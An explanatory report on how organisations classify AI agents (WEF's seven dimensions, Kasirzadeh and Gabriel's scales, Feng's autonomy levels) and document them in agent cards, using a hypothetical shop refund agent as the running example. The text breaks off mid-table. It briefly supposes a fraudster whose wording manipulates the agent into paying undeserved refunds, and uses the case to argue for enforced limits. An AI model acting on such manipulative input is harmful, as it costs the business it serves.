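# Classifying AI agents and documenting them in agent cards before deployment

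## What are agent classification and agent cards?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, while an agent can also look up the order, write to the customer and issue a refund. Agent classification means describing an agent by a fixed set of properties, such as how much it does without human direction and what it has permission to do. An agent card is a structured description of one agent. Several bodies now recommend that organisations classify an agent, write a card for it, or do both before deploying it.

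The best-known proposal comes from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. In November 2025 it published a classification in *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper written with the consultancy Capgemini. Its May 2026 playbook with the same main title, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), added a separate record of what an organisation authorises an agent to do in a particular workflow.

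### The parts of an agent

Accounts of an agent's components differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Singapore's official guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers the core components in its first chapter, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists five of them. The model does the central reasoning. Instructions set the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. Memory holds information from earlier interactions, planning turns a task into a series of steps, and tools connect the agent to other systems. Permissions belong on the list too, because giving an agent a tool that can rewrite a database is very different from giving it one that can only read it. Ordinary software, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, feeds text to the model and passes its requests to the tools.

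A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads orders, emails customers, pays refunds of up to €100 itself and passes larger ones to a person. Its model is a general-purpose language model from another company, trained without reference to this shop. Its instructions contain the returns policy. Its tools are connections to the order database, an email account and a payment service. Its permissions let it read orders and pay out up to €100.

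A developer can put that €100 limit in the model's instructions, which the model will usually follow, or in the payment service, which will reject any larger payment whatever the model outputs. The World Economic Forum's playbook favours controls that are hard to bypass, such as tool permissions and transaction limits. If an agent card says only "refund limit: €100", the shop can't tell which kind of limit the agent has.

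### Why a description of the model is not enough

One reason a shop needs more than a model's name and published test scores is that the scores depend on the harness. A published score applies to the harness the testers used, and a customer will often run the model in a different one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Six leading models tested in the standardised harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, about half the 9.5-point difference between the two harnesses.

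Those figures come from a public leaderboard, where more than one thing can vary at once. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions that call for web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, another wrote a full plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures rather than left out. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the structured scaffolds.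 The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, which is a flaw in the comparison. It hardly matters to a buyer, because a description of the model leaves out the tools as well as the scaffold.

Other measured effects of the harness are smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest of those gaps was clearly distinguishable from chance. However, one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) as another for each solved task. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows across languages, the harness made a difference of up to 22.5 points for some models and less than one point for GLM-5.1.

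Zhang and colleagues claim that changing the harness often causes as much variance in scores as changing the model, or more. This evidence as a whole doesn't support a claim that strong. They also limit it to long tasks and models of similar strength, so it doesn't cover a refund, which takes few steps. But to justify documenting agents, it is enough that B(M, H) can shift substantially with H and that nobody can tell from the model's name whether it will.

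Success rates probably matter less to the shop than the damage the agent could do. Suppose a fraudster finds wording that gets the agent to pay undeserved refunds, and sends 40 such claims before anyone notices. With the €100 limit, the shop loses at most €4,000. With a €1,000 limit, the same trick costs up to €40,000, even with the same model and tools. If the shop removes the payment tool, so that the agent only drafts refunds for staff to approve, the fraudster gets nothing unless staff approve the drafts. If the shop instead keeps the payment tool and the €100 limit but adds a tool that exports customer records, the worst case becomes a data breach.

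The World Economic Forum's playbook likewise says, in general terms, that the same underlying agent can carry very different risks depending on whether it can contact outsiders, alter records, export data or trigger payments. It also recommends spending caps and rate limits, mainly to stop an agent from running up operating costs through repeated tool calls. The refund agent also needs a cap on its total payouts, because a limit on each refund doesn't limit the total.

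### Classification and documentation

Classifying an agent means rating it on a few scales that are the same for every agent. The World Economic Forum uses seven dimensions, including autonomy (how far an agent decides for itself what to do and when) and authority (what it is permitted to do). In its white paper, classification comes first and informs testing, risk assessment and the choice of safeguards. Fixed scales let a company compare its agents. A company with thirty agents cannot give all of them the same scrutiny, so it needs a consistent way to decide which ones get more.

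Documenting an agent means recording which model and tools it uses, what tests it has undergone and its known failures. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) lists several audiences for this information: users who need to understand an agent's limits, auditors deciding where to look, policymakers who need evidence, developers and the wider public.

Classification and documentation each partly make up for the other's weakness. A classification deliberately omits detail, so a refund agent with a €100 limit and one with a €1,000 limit might get the same rating on a scale of authority. Documentation keeps the detail, but long documents are hard to compare, and a manager can't tell from them how much supervision is enough. An agent card can combine the two by including the classification as one of its entries.

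Agent cards follow several earlier documentation formats. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe the data used to train a model. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which cover a model's characteristics, test results and known limitations. System cards, such as OpenAI's August 2024 card for GPT-4o, cover a model built into an application, the risks of that use and the measures taken against them. Agents add tools, memory and the ability to act. In February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) listed a dozen kinds of documentation for AI systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, but found nothing comparable for agents apart from the cards in their own project.

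### Three things called an "agent card"

Their claim holds only for one meaning of the term. Within a single year, three groups used "agent card" for different things.

The AI Agent Index came first, in February 2025. It is a public database of deployed agents, and its agent cards are records for people to read. Casper and colleagues filled in 33 fields for each of 67 agents, covering the developer, the agent's components, its safeguards and its evaluations. They wrote the cards from public information, then sent the drafts to the developers for correction. They entered "None" or "Unknown" where they found nothing, so cards of this kind can show what a developer has not published, unlike the developer's own brochure. Staufer and colleagues continued the work with 45 fields on 30 agents.

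In April 2025 Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common language for agents from different companies. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "Agent Card", a machine-readable file in JSON, a standard data format. An agent with a task to hand over reads other agents' cards, picks a suitable agent and sends it the task. A customer's shopping assistant could use these cards to find the shop's refund agent and file a claim.

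A2A cards are designed to reveal little about how an agent works. Google's early specification lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, describes the agent being called as opaque. The caller receives a card with the agent's identity, abilities, address and login method, and then receives progress reports on the task. This is enough information to send the agent a task, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy it.

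In the third meaning, an agent card is a document that helps people decide whether to adopt an agent. In December 2025, Benjamin Larsen's article *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* described the card as a "resume" that informs an organisation about an agent's capabilities before it is "onboarded". Larsen worked on AI safety at the World Economic Forum and contributed to the November white paper. The white paper compares adopting an agent to taking on a new employee, but it doesn't describe agent cards as résumés. It mentions them only when explaining A2A, in one passage that likens them to model cards and in the diagram beside it. Larsen's article appeared on the Forum's website under a notice that the views are the author's alone. It presents the seven dimensions alongside the résumé idea but gives no template, so what such a résumé should contain remained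 open.

The World Economic Forum's playbook then made the term "agent card" even more ambiguous. It places agent cards after model cards and system cards, as technical documentation of an agent's components, tools, memory and intended behaviour. But it cites a web page about the A2A card, a format built for agents that do not expose their tools or memory. A shop that asks a supplier for "the agent card" could therefore receive a valid A2A file with almost none of the information it wanted.

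### Provider and adopter

The World Economic Forum uses the term "provider" for whoever supplies an agent, or the platform or tools behind it. The adopter buys the agent or deploys it in its own work. In this example, the software company that sells the refund agent is the provider and the shop is the adopter. Another company trained the model, and the shop may see that company's documentation only second-hand.

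The provider and the shop each have information the other lacks. The provider knows how the agent was built, where it failed in testing and what changed in the last update, while the shop knows its customers, its returns policy and the tricks people try in January. The shop also decides some facts about the finished agent, including the €100 limit. The playbook accordingly has developers document the agent and adopters set the limits of its authority. For everything on the developers' side, the adopter has to rely on what the provider tells it. The white paper openly acknowledges that this includes the agent's specifications, performance and risks.

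A provider also wants to make the sale. Its card can mislead even if everything on it is true, because the provider can report only the tests that went well, or test on tidy cases that look nothing like the shop's inbox. The shop could run its own tests, but the white paper acknowledges that deployers often lack the resources to design thorough ones and will in many cases need the provider's help. The provider would then be helping to design the tests of its own claims.

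## How does the World Economic Forum classify an agent?

A shop and its provider need to describe an agent in the same terms before they can usefully discuss how to test it. The World Economic Forum's white paper offers seven dimensions: function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. The first five describe the agent itself, and the last two describe its operational context, meaning what it is used for and where it works. Whoever classifies the agent describes its function and use case in writing, then marks its position on a scale for each of the other five. Each scale runs between two words, such as "specialist" and "generalist".

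The Forum considers this more useful than sorting agents only by the data they handle, such as text or speech, or by their field. The label "customer service agent", for example, covers both a program that suggests replies for staff to edit and one that pays out money.

The paper lists Larsen, from the Forum, and five people from Capgemini as contributors. They drew on meetings, workshops and interviews with the Forum's Safe Systems and Technologies working group, which brings together chief science officers and AI producers. The acknowledgements include staff of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, many academics, and Margaret Mitchell, who led the original work on model cards. Plenty of informed people therefore had a chance to comment, but the paper doesn't report any trial in which people used the seven dimensions to classify real agents, and its four case studies are illustrations.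 The Forum's playbook, which came out of similar consultations, doesn't report such a trial either.

### The seven dimensions

An agent's function is its purpose or set of tasks, whatever setting it works in. The World Economic Forum contrasts a coding assistant that writes pieces of software with a triage assistant that prioritises patients in an emergency department. Both work inside digital systems, but they have different functions.

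Role means the breadth of the agent's tasks, from specialist to generalist. An agent that only prepares tax returns is a specialist, while a personal assistant that manages a calendar, drafts emails and searches the web is a generalist.

Predictability is the stability and repeatability of the agent's behaviour, and its scale runs from deterministic to non-deterministic. A deterministic agent always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, as a currency converter with a fixed rate does. A non-deterministic agent may vary its outputs or change as it learns. For example, a language model given the same request for a poem twice will usually write two different poems. The Forum accepts that variation can help with creative or exploratory work. It also says that predictability determines how much confidence an adopter can place in an agent's outputs and how much oversight the agent needs.

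Autonomy is "the degree to which an agent can define and pursue objectives". It ranges from simple chatbots that only answer questions to agents that plan and act independently across all the systems open to them. The Forum's example of full autonomy is a customer service agent that handles interactions, resolves queries and personalises its responses using a company's knowledge base.

Authority covers what the agent may do, such as which tools it may use, which databases it may open and whether it may carry out transactions. It ranges from read-only access to full administrative control. In one case study, a personal assistant gains authority when it moves from drafting messages to sending them.

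The use case is the domain in which the agent performs its function and the people it serves. The example is a cleaning robot that vacuums floors as part of routine home upkeep.

The last dimension, environment, runs from simple to complex. It has the most detailed definition, and the Forum cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook for it. In a simple environment, the agent has complete information, its actions have predictable results, and conditions stay the same. Each task is independent of the others, the number of possible states or actions is finite, and no other actor affects the result. In a complex environment, information is incomplete or noisy, outcomes are uncertain, conditions change, and other agents' behaviour affects the result. A fraud detection agent at an online bank works in a complex environment because it can see transactions but not a customer's intentions,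 fraudsters keep changing their methods, and each detection affects later assessments.

### Autonomy and automation

The World Economic Forum distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated system reliably carries out predefined functions under specified conditions, without human help. An autonomous system has some freedom to choose what to do and when, and it adapts when conditions change.

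The time a system spends without supervision is a poor guide to its autonomy. An ordinary program at the online shop could pay every claim under €100 filed within 30 days without human help, but it would have no autonomy in the Forum's sense because a programmer had already made every decision. The refund agent can also run all night unattended, but it works out from a rambling email whether the customer is complaining about a fault or a late delivery, and decides whether to ask for a photograph before paying.

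The World Economic Forum's playbook distinguishes agents from automation in nearly the same way. Under its definition, a fully scripted workflow is automation, but an agent can run on simple or deterministic logic as long as nobody has fixed its steps beforehand.

The white paper blurs its own distinction between autonomy and automation by using a scale of driving automation as its model for grading autonomy. The scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The Forum suggests that a similar spectrum could suit AI agents and describes its two ends, but it doesn't define any levels in between. Other groups have tried to fill that gap with their own scales.

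### Who decides how autonomous an agent is?

According to the World Economic Forum, autonomy and authority are design choices rather than inherent properties of a system. An organisation can set them to suit the agent's purpose and risks, and can change them during assessment or while the agent is running. It can also combine them in different ways. The shop could lower the refund agent's authority by taking away its payment tool, and leave its autonomy mostly unchanged by still letting it decide how to investigate each claim. Or the shop could keep the payment tool and the €100 limit but require a member of staff to approve every step, which would mainly reduce the agent's autonomy.

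Other work supports the separation. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, treats autonomy as depending on how someone configures a system, whatever tools it has. The tools determine the agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An action space isn't quite the same as authority, though. If the refund agent's €100 limit exists only in its instructions, its action space still includes a €5,000 refund that it has no authority to make.

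A provider can't determine these two ratings alone, because they depend on choices the shop makes later. At most, the provider can document the range of settings the product allows and its defaults. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) adds that the right degree of autonomy depends partly on the deploying organisation's institutional maturity, so two shops might reasonably choose different settings for the same product.

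However, "design choice" describes authority better than autonomy. A payment service can enforce a limit, but how independently an agent works also depends on the habits of the people using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concluded that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

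Users can approve fewer actions and still pay attention. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving actions to watching for trouble. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to check, so the pattern may not hold for other work. But the shop still has reason to watch for changes in how its employees supervise the agent. If the employee who reviews refunds above €100 starts approving all of them at a glance, the agent has become more autonomous in practice, even though nobody has changed a setting.

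### The robot vacuum and the refund agent

The white paper gives written reasons for a full set of ratings only once, for a robot vacuum cleaner. The example is a slightly odd choice for a paper mainly about agents built on language models, but it shows how the scales work. The table shows the World Economic Forum's ratings alongside two classifications of the refund agent, each by a hypothetical rater who has read the definitions carefully.

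| Dimension | Robot vacuum | Refund agent, rater A | Refund agent, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Navigates indoors and cleans floors | Handles refund claims | Handles refund claims |
| Role | Specialist | Specialist | Specialist, with some generalist ability |
| Predictability | Deterministic | Non-deterministic | Close to deterministic |
| Autonomy | Medium | High | Medium |
| Authority | Low | Low | Fairly high |
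| Use case | Home vacuuming | After-sales service for an online shop | After-sales service for an online shop |
| Environment | Moderate | Complex | Moderate |

The vacuum is a specialist because it does one job. Its autonomy is medium because it works independently, but only within the mapped areas of the home. Its authority is low because it can only sense, move and vacuum. The home counts as a moderate environment because obstacles occasionally move.

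The raters agree on the refund agent's function and use case, and nearly agree on its role. Rater B hesitates because the Forum defines role by the tasks an agent *can* perform, but the agent in its tax example is *designed* only for tax returns. The refund agent's design is narrow, but it has a general-purpose model and an email account, so it may well answer unrelated requests, such as a customer asking for a recipe.

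The raters judge predictability by different outputs. Rater A compares the agent's emails and finds that it words them differently each time. Rater B gives the agent the same claim repeatedly and finds that it always pays the same amount. The Forum's definition refers to outputs but doesn't specify which ones count.

For autonomy, rater A can point to the Forum's own example of full autonomy, a customer service agent much like this one. In Anthropic's study, too, agents triaging customer service requests scored above 6 out of 10 for autonomy, as estimated by the company's model Claude. Rater B replies that the refund agent acts only when a customer writes in and has to follow a returns policy, much as the vacuum has to stay within its map. A third rater could even argue for "low", because the Forum's definition includes *defining* objectives, and the refund agent never chooses its own. The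 Forum's playbook later dropped that part and defined autonomy as the degree to which an agent decides how to pursue an objective, sets its sub-goals and acts without real-time human direction. This definition is better, and it gives the refund agent a higher autonomy rating.

The raters disagree further about authority. The scale runs from read-only access to administrative control, which are both levels of access to a computer system. Rater A marks the agent low because it can only read orders and make small payments. Rater B notes that it spends the shop's money and writes to customers in the shop's name, and neither has an obvious place on that scale. The playbook is clearer here too, because it counts transactions as a form of authority, along with acting on an organisation's behalf and, where the organisation explicitly grants it, making binding commitments.

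The raters disagree about the environment because the scale combines several properties. Rater A chooses "complex" because the case resembles the bank fraud example: the agent can't see whether a vase really arrived broken, and customers may lie, using tricks that change with the season. But the environment is simple in other respects, since the agent has only a few possible actions (pay, refuse, ask for more information or pass the claim on) and most claims are unrelated. The Forum doesn't explain how to rate an environment that is simple in some respects and complex in others, so rater B chooses the middle rating.

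### Problems with the definitions

The word "role" is likely to confuse people, and "breadth" would have been clearer. In ordinary use an employee's role is their job, so a shop that fills in "role: refund handler" has described the agent's function instead. The white paper adds to the confusion by defining function as, among other things, the agent's "specific role". The World Economic Forum's playbook also uses "role" in the everyday sense, in its instruction to define what the agent is there to do. An organisation that follows both documents will therefore use one word for two different things.

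Use case has a similar problem. The World Economic Forum defines it as the domain and environment in which the agent works, but environment is a separate dimension. In the vacuum example, the function is cleaning floors and the use case is home vacuuming, so the use case adds little except that the floors are in a home.

The treatment of predictability is a more serious problem, because an adopter could draw the wrong conclusion about safety from it. Determinism guarantees only that identical inputs give identical outputs. Suppose the refund agent misreads the returns deadline whenever an order arrives in two parcels. It could be deterministic and still refuse valid claims every time this happens. If it instead wrote a different email to every customer but always paid the right amount, it would be non-deterministic but reliable in the respect that matters most to the shop.

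*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs. By the paper's measure, an agent that fails a task on every attempt has perfectly consistent outcomes. Predictability is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. Robustness includes coping with the same request in different words, which matters a great deal for refunds because two customers with the same complaint will rarely phrase it identically. A deterministic agent could refund one and refuse the other on every run.

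The Forum is right that deterministic agents are easier to validate. If an agent always treats a claim the same way, the shop only has to test that claim once. But that test doesn't show how the agent will treat other claims. The scale also does little to distinguish language-model agents from one another, since most will sit towards the non-deterministic end unless raters judge the agents' decisions rather than their wording, as rater B did.

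The vacuum example adds to the confusion. The Forum calls the vacuum deterministic because it follows specific instructions and task planning, but then adds that it "may follow unspecified routes". Both can be true, since a deterministic program can work out a route that nobody specified and will work out the same one again from the same starting point in the same room. The case study doesn't make clear whether the vacuum would repeat its route under identical conditions. If it would, the remark about routes belongs under autonomy, where the Forum discusses an agent's freedom to choose what to do. If it might not, "deterministic" is the wrong rating.

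The classification also omits whether anyone can undo what the agent does. Anthropic's study gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The refund agent sends such emails all day, but rater A's "low authority" rating doesn't reflect this. The playbook fills the gap by adding the term "consequential event" for an output with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects, and it asks organisations to record whether each one is reversible.

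### Scales without thresholds

None of the five scales has a threshold. The World Economic Forum rates the vacuum's autonomy "medium" and its environment "moderate" without defining either word. A month later Larsen described the same vacuum's environment as "relatively simple". The difference is small, but if one person can describe the same environment in two ways, two companies will probably describe similar agents differently.

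The white paper also has no rule for combining the ratings. It says that highly autonomous, highly authorised and non-deterministic behaviour in a complex context may perform strongly but carries greater risk. This shows only which end of each scale is riskier, so if one agent is further along every scale than another, it is the riskier of the two. Suppose the shop also has a database agent with full administrative rights that acts only when an employee gives it a command. It has more authority than the refund agent but less autonomy, so the shop can't use the scheme to decide which one to examine first. Such cases would be common. If agents' positions on the four scales were unrelated, one agent would be further along all of them in only one pair in eight. Positions probably are related, so the true share may be higher, but many pairs would still have no ranking. The Forum's case study of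 a self-driving vehicle mentions a quantitative risk score weighted by autonomy and authority but doesn't give the weights.

A defender of the scheme can reply, with some support, that a profile is meant to prompt questions and that a single score would do harm. Larsen's article presents the seven dimensions as questions, such as what permissions the agent has and how far it can plan and act independently. The white paper describes an agent's impact as a profile that emerges from how the dimensions interact. There is also good reason to distrust a single score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

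The disagreements between the two raters are useful. To settle the one about predictability, the shop has to decide which outputs need to be stable, and the one about authority leads it to ask whether anyone has capped the agent's total payouts. A shop would benefit from the seven dimensions even if it used them only as a meeting agenda.

But the Forum also wants people to use the ratings to compare agents and make decisions about oversight. Larsen adds that the dimensions help providers, adopters and users communicate their expectations. All of these uses require the provider and the shop to mean roughly the same thing by "medium autonomy".

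*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a test of four classification schemes that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. More than 360 people read short descriptions of real AI systems and produced over 1,800 classifications. According to the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a classification counted as consistent only if at least 65% of respondents gave the same answer and it matched an expert's. The best schemes produced more than twice as many consistent and accurate classifications as the worst. Under all four, people rated a system's impact well but struggled to rate its autonomy.

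The 2020 test used systems that predate today's agents, and the respondents had only brief descriptions of them. Employees who had worked with an agent for a month should do better. However, an employee deciding whether to buy one may have little more than the provider's description, much as the respondents did.

Aiken's results also suggest improvements. People did better when they had a written summary of the dimensions and levels. Their answers varied more when a description left out the specific use case, which supports the Forum's decision to include that dimension. They rated autonomy more consistently when the levels were "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were "high", "medium" and "low", the kind of labels the Forum uses. The shop can keep the Forum's labels and write the relevant fact beside each mark. Two raters may disagree on whether the refund agent's autonomy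 is medium or high, but both can check an entry that reads "pays claims of up to €100 without approval, and passes larger ones to a person".

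## How do other classification schemes differ?

The World Economic Forum names the two ends of each scale but doesn't define the steps in between. Two research papers from 2025 define every step on their scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent on four dimensions with six steps each. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, has a single scale of five levels, each named after the user's role.

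### Four dimensions with defined steps

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel started from seven computer science definitions of an agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and looked for what they have in common. In their reading, all seven involve acting autonomously, affecting an environment and pursuing goals. Only some include breadth of ability, which became the fourth dimension of their scheme.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At A.0 the system does only what a person dictates, at A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 it automates several while a person stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is well aligned, has limited capabilities and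 can't affect anything outside a contained space.

Efficacy is an agent's power to change its environment. A rater decides whether the impact the agent can have is none, minor, intermediate or comprehensive, and whether the environment is simulated, "mediated" or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who act on its output. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment. Minor impact in a simulation gets E.1, and each step up in impact or environment adds one, so comprehensive control of a physical environment gets E.5.

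Goal complexity starts at GC.0, where an agent has no goal. At GC.1 the agent pursues a single goal directly, and at GC.2 it needs a longer sequence of actions to reach its goal. At GC.3 it breaks a goal into subgoals, at GC.4 it has to balance and order many subgoals, and at GC.5 it can generate its own goals. Generality starts at G.0, where an agent has no ability in any domain. An agent can do one task at G.1, a family of related tasks at G.2, several different kinds of task at G.3, most human cognitive work at G.4, and all of it at G.5.

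Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the scheme to four systems, all now old. The last row of the table applies it to the refund agent.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
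| Refund agent | A.3 or A.4 | E.2 or E.3 | GC.2 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude both have an autonomy rating of A.3, so that rating alone doesn't show that AlphaGo could only play Go while Claude could operate a computer. The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, because it only drives.

The refund agent fits two autonomy steps. It fits A.3 because it handles most claims alone but needs a person to decide large ones. It also fits A.4 because it handles every claim alone in certain circumstances, namely when the refund is €100 or less. So defining the steps reduces disagreement between raters but doesn't eliminate it.

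Efficacy is harder to rate because none of the three environments suits software that moves money. The agent's payments are real, need no human intermediary and involve no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude, which they place mainly in a mediated environment while noting that it can act more directly through computer operations. The lack of a suitable environment is a serious gap in a scheme for AI agents, since agents like the payment agent do nearly all their work through such operations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the efficacy scores heuristics and suggest that reversibility, speed and scale might be worth adding.

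### Levels named after the user's part

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To illustrate the levels, they imagine giving one agent the same request five times, with the same model, tools and computer. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent to suggest search terms or summarise a report. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only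 when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but can't otherwise intervene.

Each level also requires a product to include certain controls. An L2 agent needs a way to pass control back and forth, and an L4 agent needs a way to request approval, along with settings that determine when it does. These requirements are probably the most useful part of the scheme for a buyer. If a provider describes its refund agent as L4, for example, the shop can ask to see the approval settings.

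The levels suit a research assistant better than a refund agent, because the person who asks for a research report also supervises the work. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. In the shop, the customer makes the request and an employee approves large refunds. If the employee counted as the user, the agent would be L4. But under the paper's definition the user is the customer, who approves nothing and mostly answers questions about a broken vase, and none of the five roles describes that well.

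### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer would be a third party, which could be a government body like the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit like the AI evaluator METR, or a company.

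The developer would submit a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. The developer would have to renew it after a change to the agent's tools or environment, though renewal might be faster for a small change.

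To test the stated level, the issuer needs a way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold *T*, it is L5. If not, a person or another AI agent provides help typical of L4, such as approvals, then L3 help if the agent still falls short, and so on. The agent's level is the highest one at which its success rate is at least *T*.

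This procedure partly measures competence, which the paper distinguishes from autonomy. For example, a badly built refund agent might pay every claim without asking anyone. It would fail the unaided round because it pays undeserved claims, so it couldn't be L5, even though it acts without supervision. A stricter threshold could also lower an agent's level even if the agent hadn't changed.

Even an accurate certificate would leave out much of what the shop needs to know. The refund agent would be L4 whether its limit was €100 or €1,000, as long as an employee approved anything larger. Feng and colleagues similarly note that an L5 agent that can earn money on its own may be no riskier than an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do the same.

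### The analogy with driving

Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which bases its risk tiers partly on Feng and colleagues' levels, traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known modern version is SAE J3016, the driving scale that the Forum also used as its model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the driving levels as depending on how restricted the environment is, who is responsible for the driving, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

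Kasirzadeh and Gabriel openly adapt the driving levels. Their A.4, for example, closely follows Level 4, at which a car drives itself under specific conditions without a driver needing to intervene. Feng and colleagues don't cite the standard, but their scheme also uses numbered levels that depend on what is left for a person to do.

The analogy works less well for agents because driving is a single job with a known set of parts. An engineer can list steering, braking and watching the road, and check which of them the car handles. "The majority of tasks" is much vaguer for an agent that might receive any kind of customer email.

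An agent product can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues found products that work at L1 in ordinary chat and at L3 to L5 when doing "deep research". A car can also change level when the driver switches on a feature, but the driver normally knows it has changed. Staufer and colleagues warn that people using a chat agent may not anticipate which requests will trigger consequential actions.

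The same level number can mean different things on different scales. At Level 3 of driving automation, the person must be ready to take over, while at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, the person makes the critical decisions along the way. A.3 looks closer to Feng's L3, where the agent does most tasks and consults the user, than to Feng's L2, which Staufer and colleagues treat as its equivalent. In a comparison that Cihon and colleagues compiled, "level 3" can also mean that a doctor chooses a medical robot's plan, that an AI system acts unless a person vetoes the action, or that an AI system completes tasks of up to a few hours.

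### How far the field agrees

In *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), Lassiter and Bent survey the criteria, metrics and benchmarks that researchers use for agents, and report that "agent" still has no standard definition. They group the tests under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying logically consistent in memory, context and intent).

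Their survey suggests that researchers largely agree on which topics matter but not on how to grade them. It lists four scales for autonomy alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what the agent does, Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, and Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role. The OECD's four levels depend on whether a person must act, must approve, can step in or is not involved.

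Two of these scales use the same job titles in the opposite order. In Morris's scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng's, the titles describe the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. An agent card that lists only "autonomy: consultant" could therefore describe an AI that contributes only when someone calls on it, or one that runs the project and occasionally asks the user for advice.

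Some definitions are also unfinished. Lassiter and Bent point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale depends on "mastering" tasks but has no criteria for mastery. They suggest borrowing criteria from behavioural researchers, who look at how accurately someone performs a task and how often they reach that standard.

The table compares the three schemes with the Forum's.

| World Economic Forum | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues | Lassiter and Bent |
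|---|---|---|---|
| Function and use case | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Role (breadth of tasks) | Generality | Missing | Generality, under learning and adaptation |
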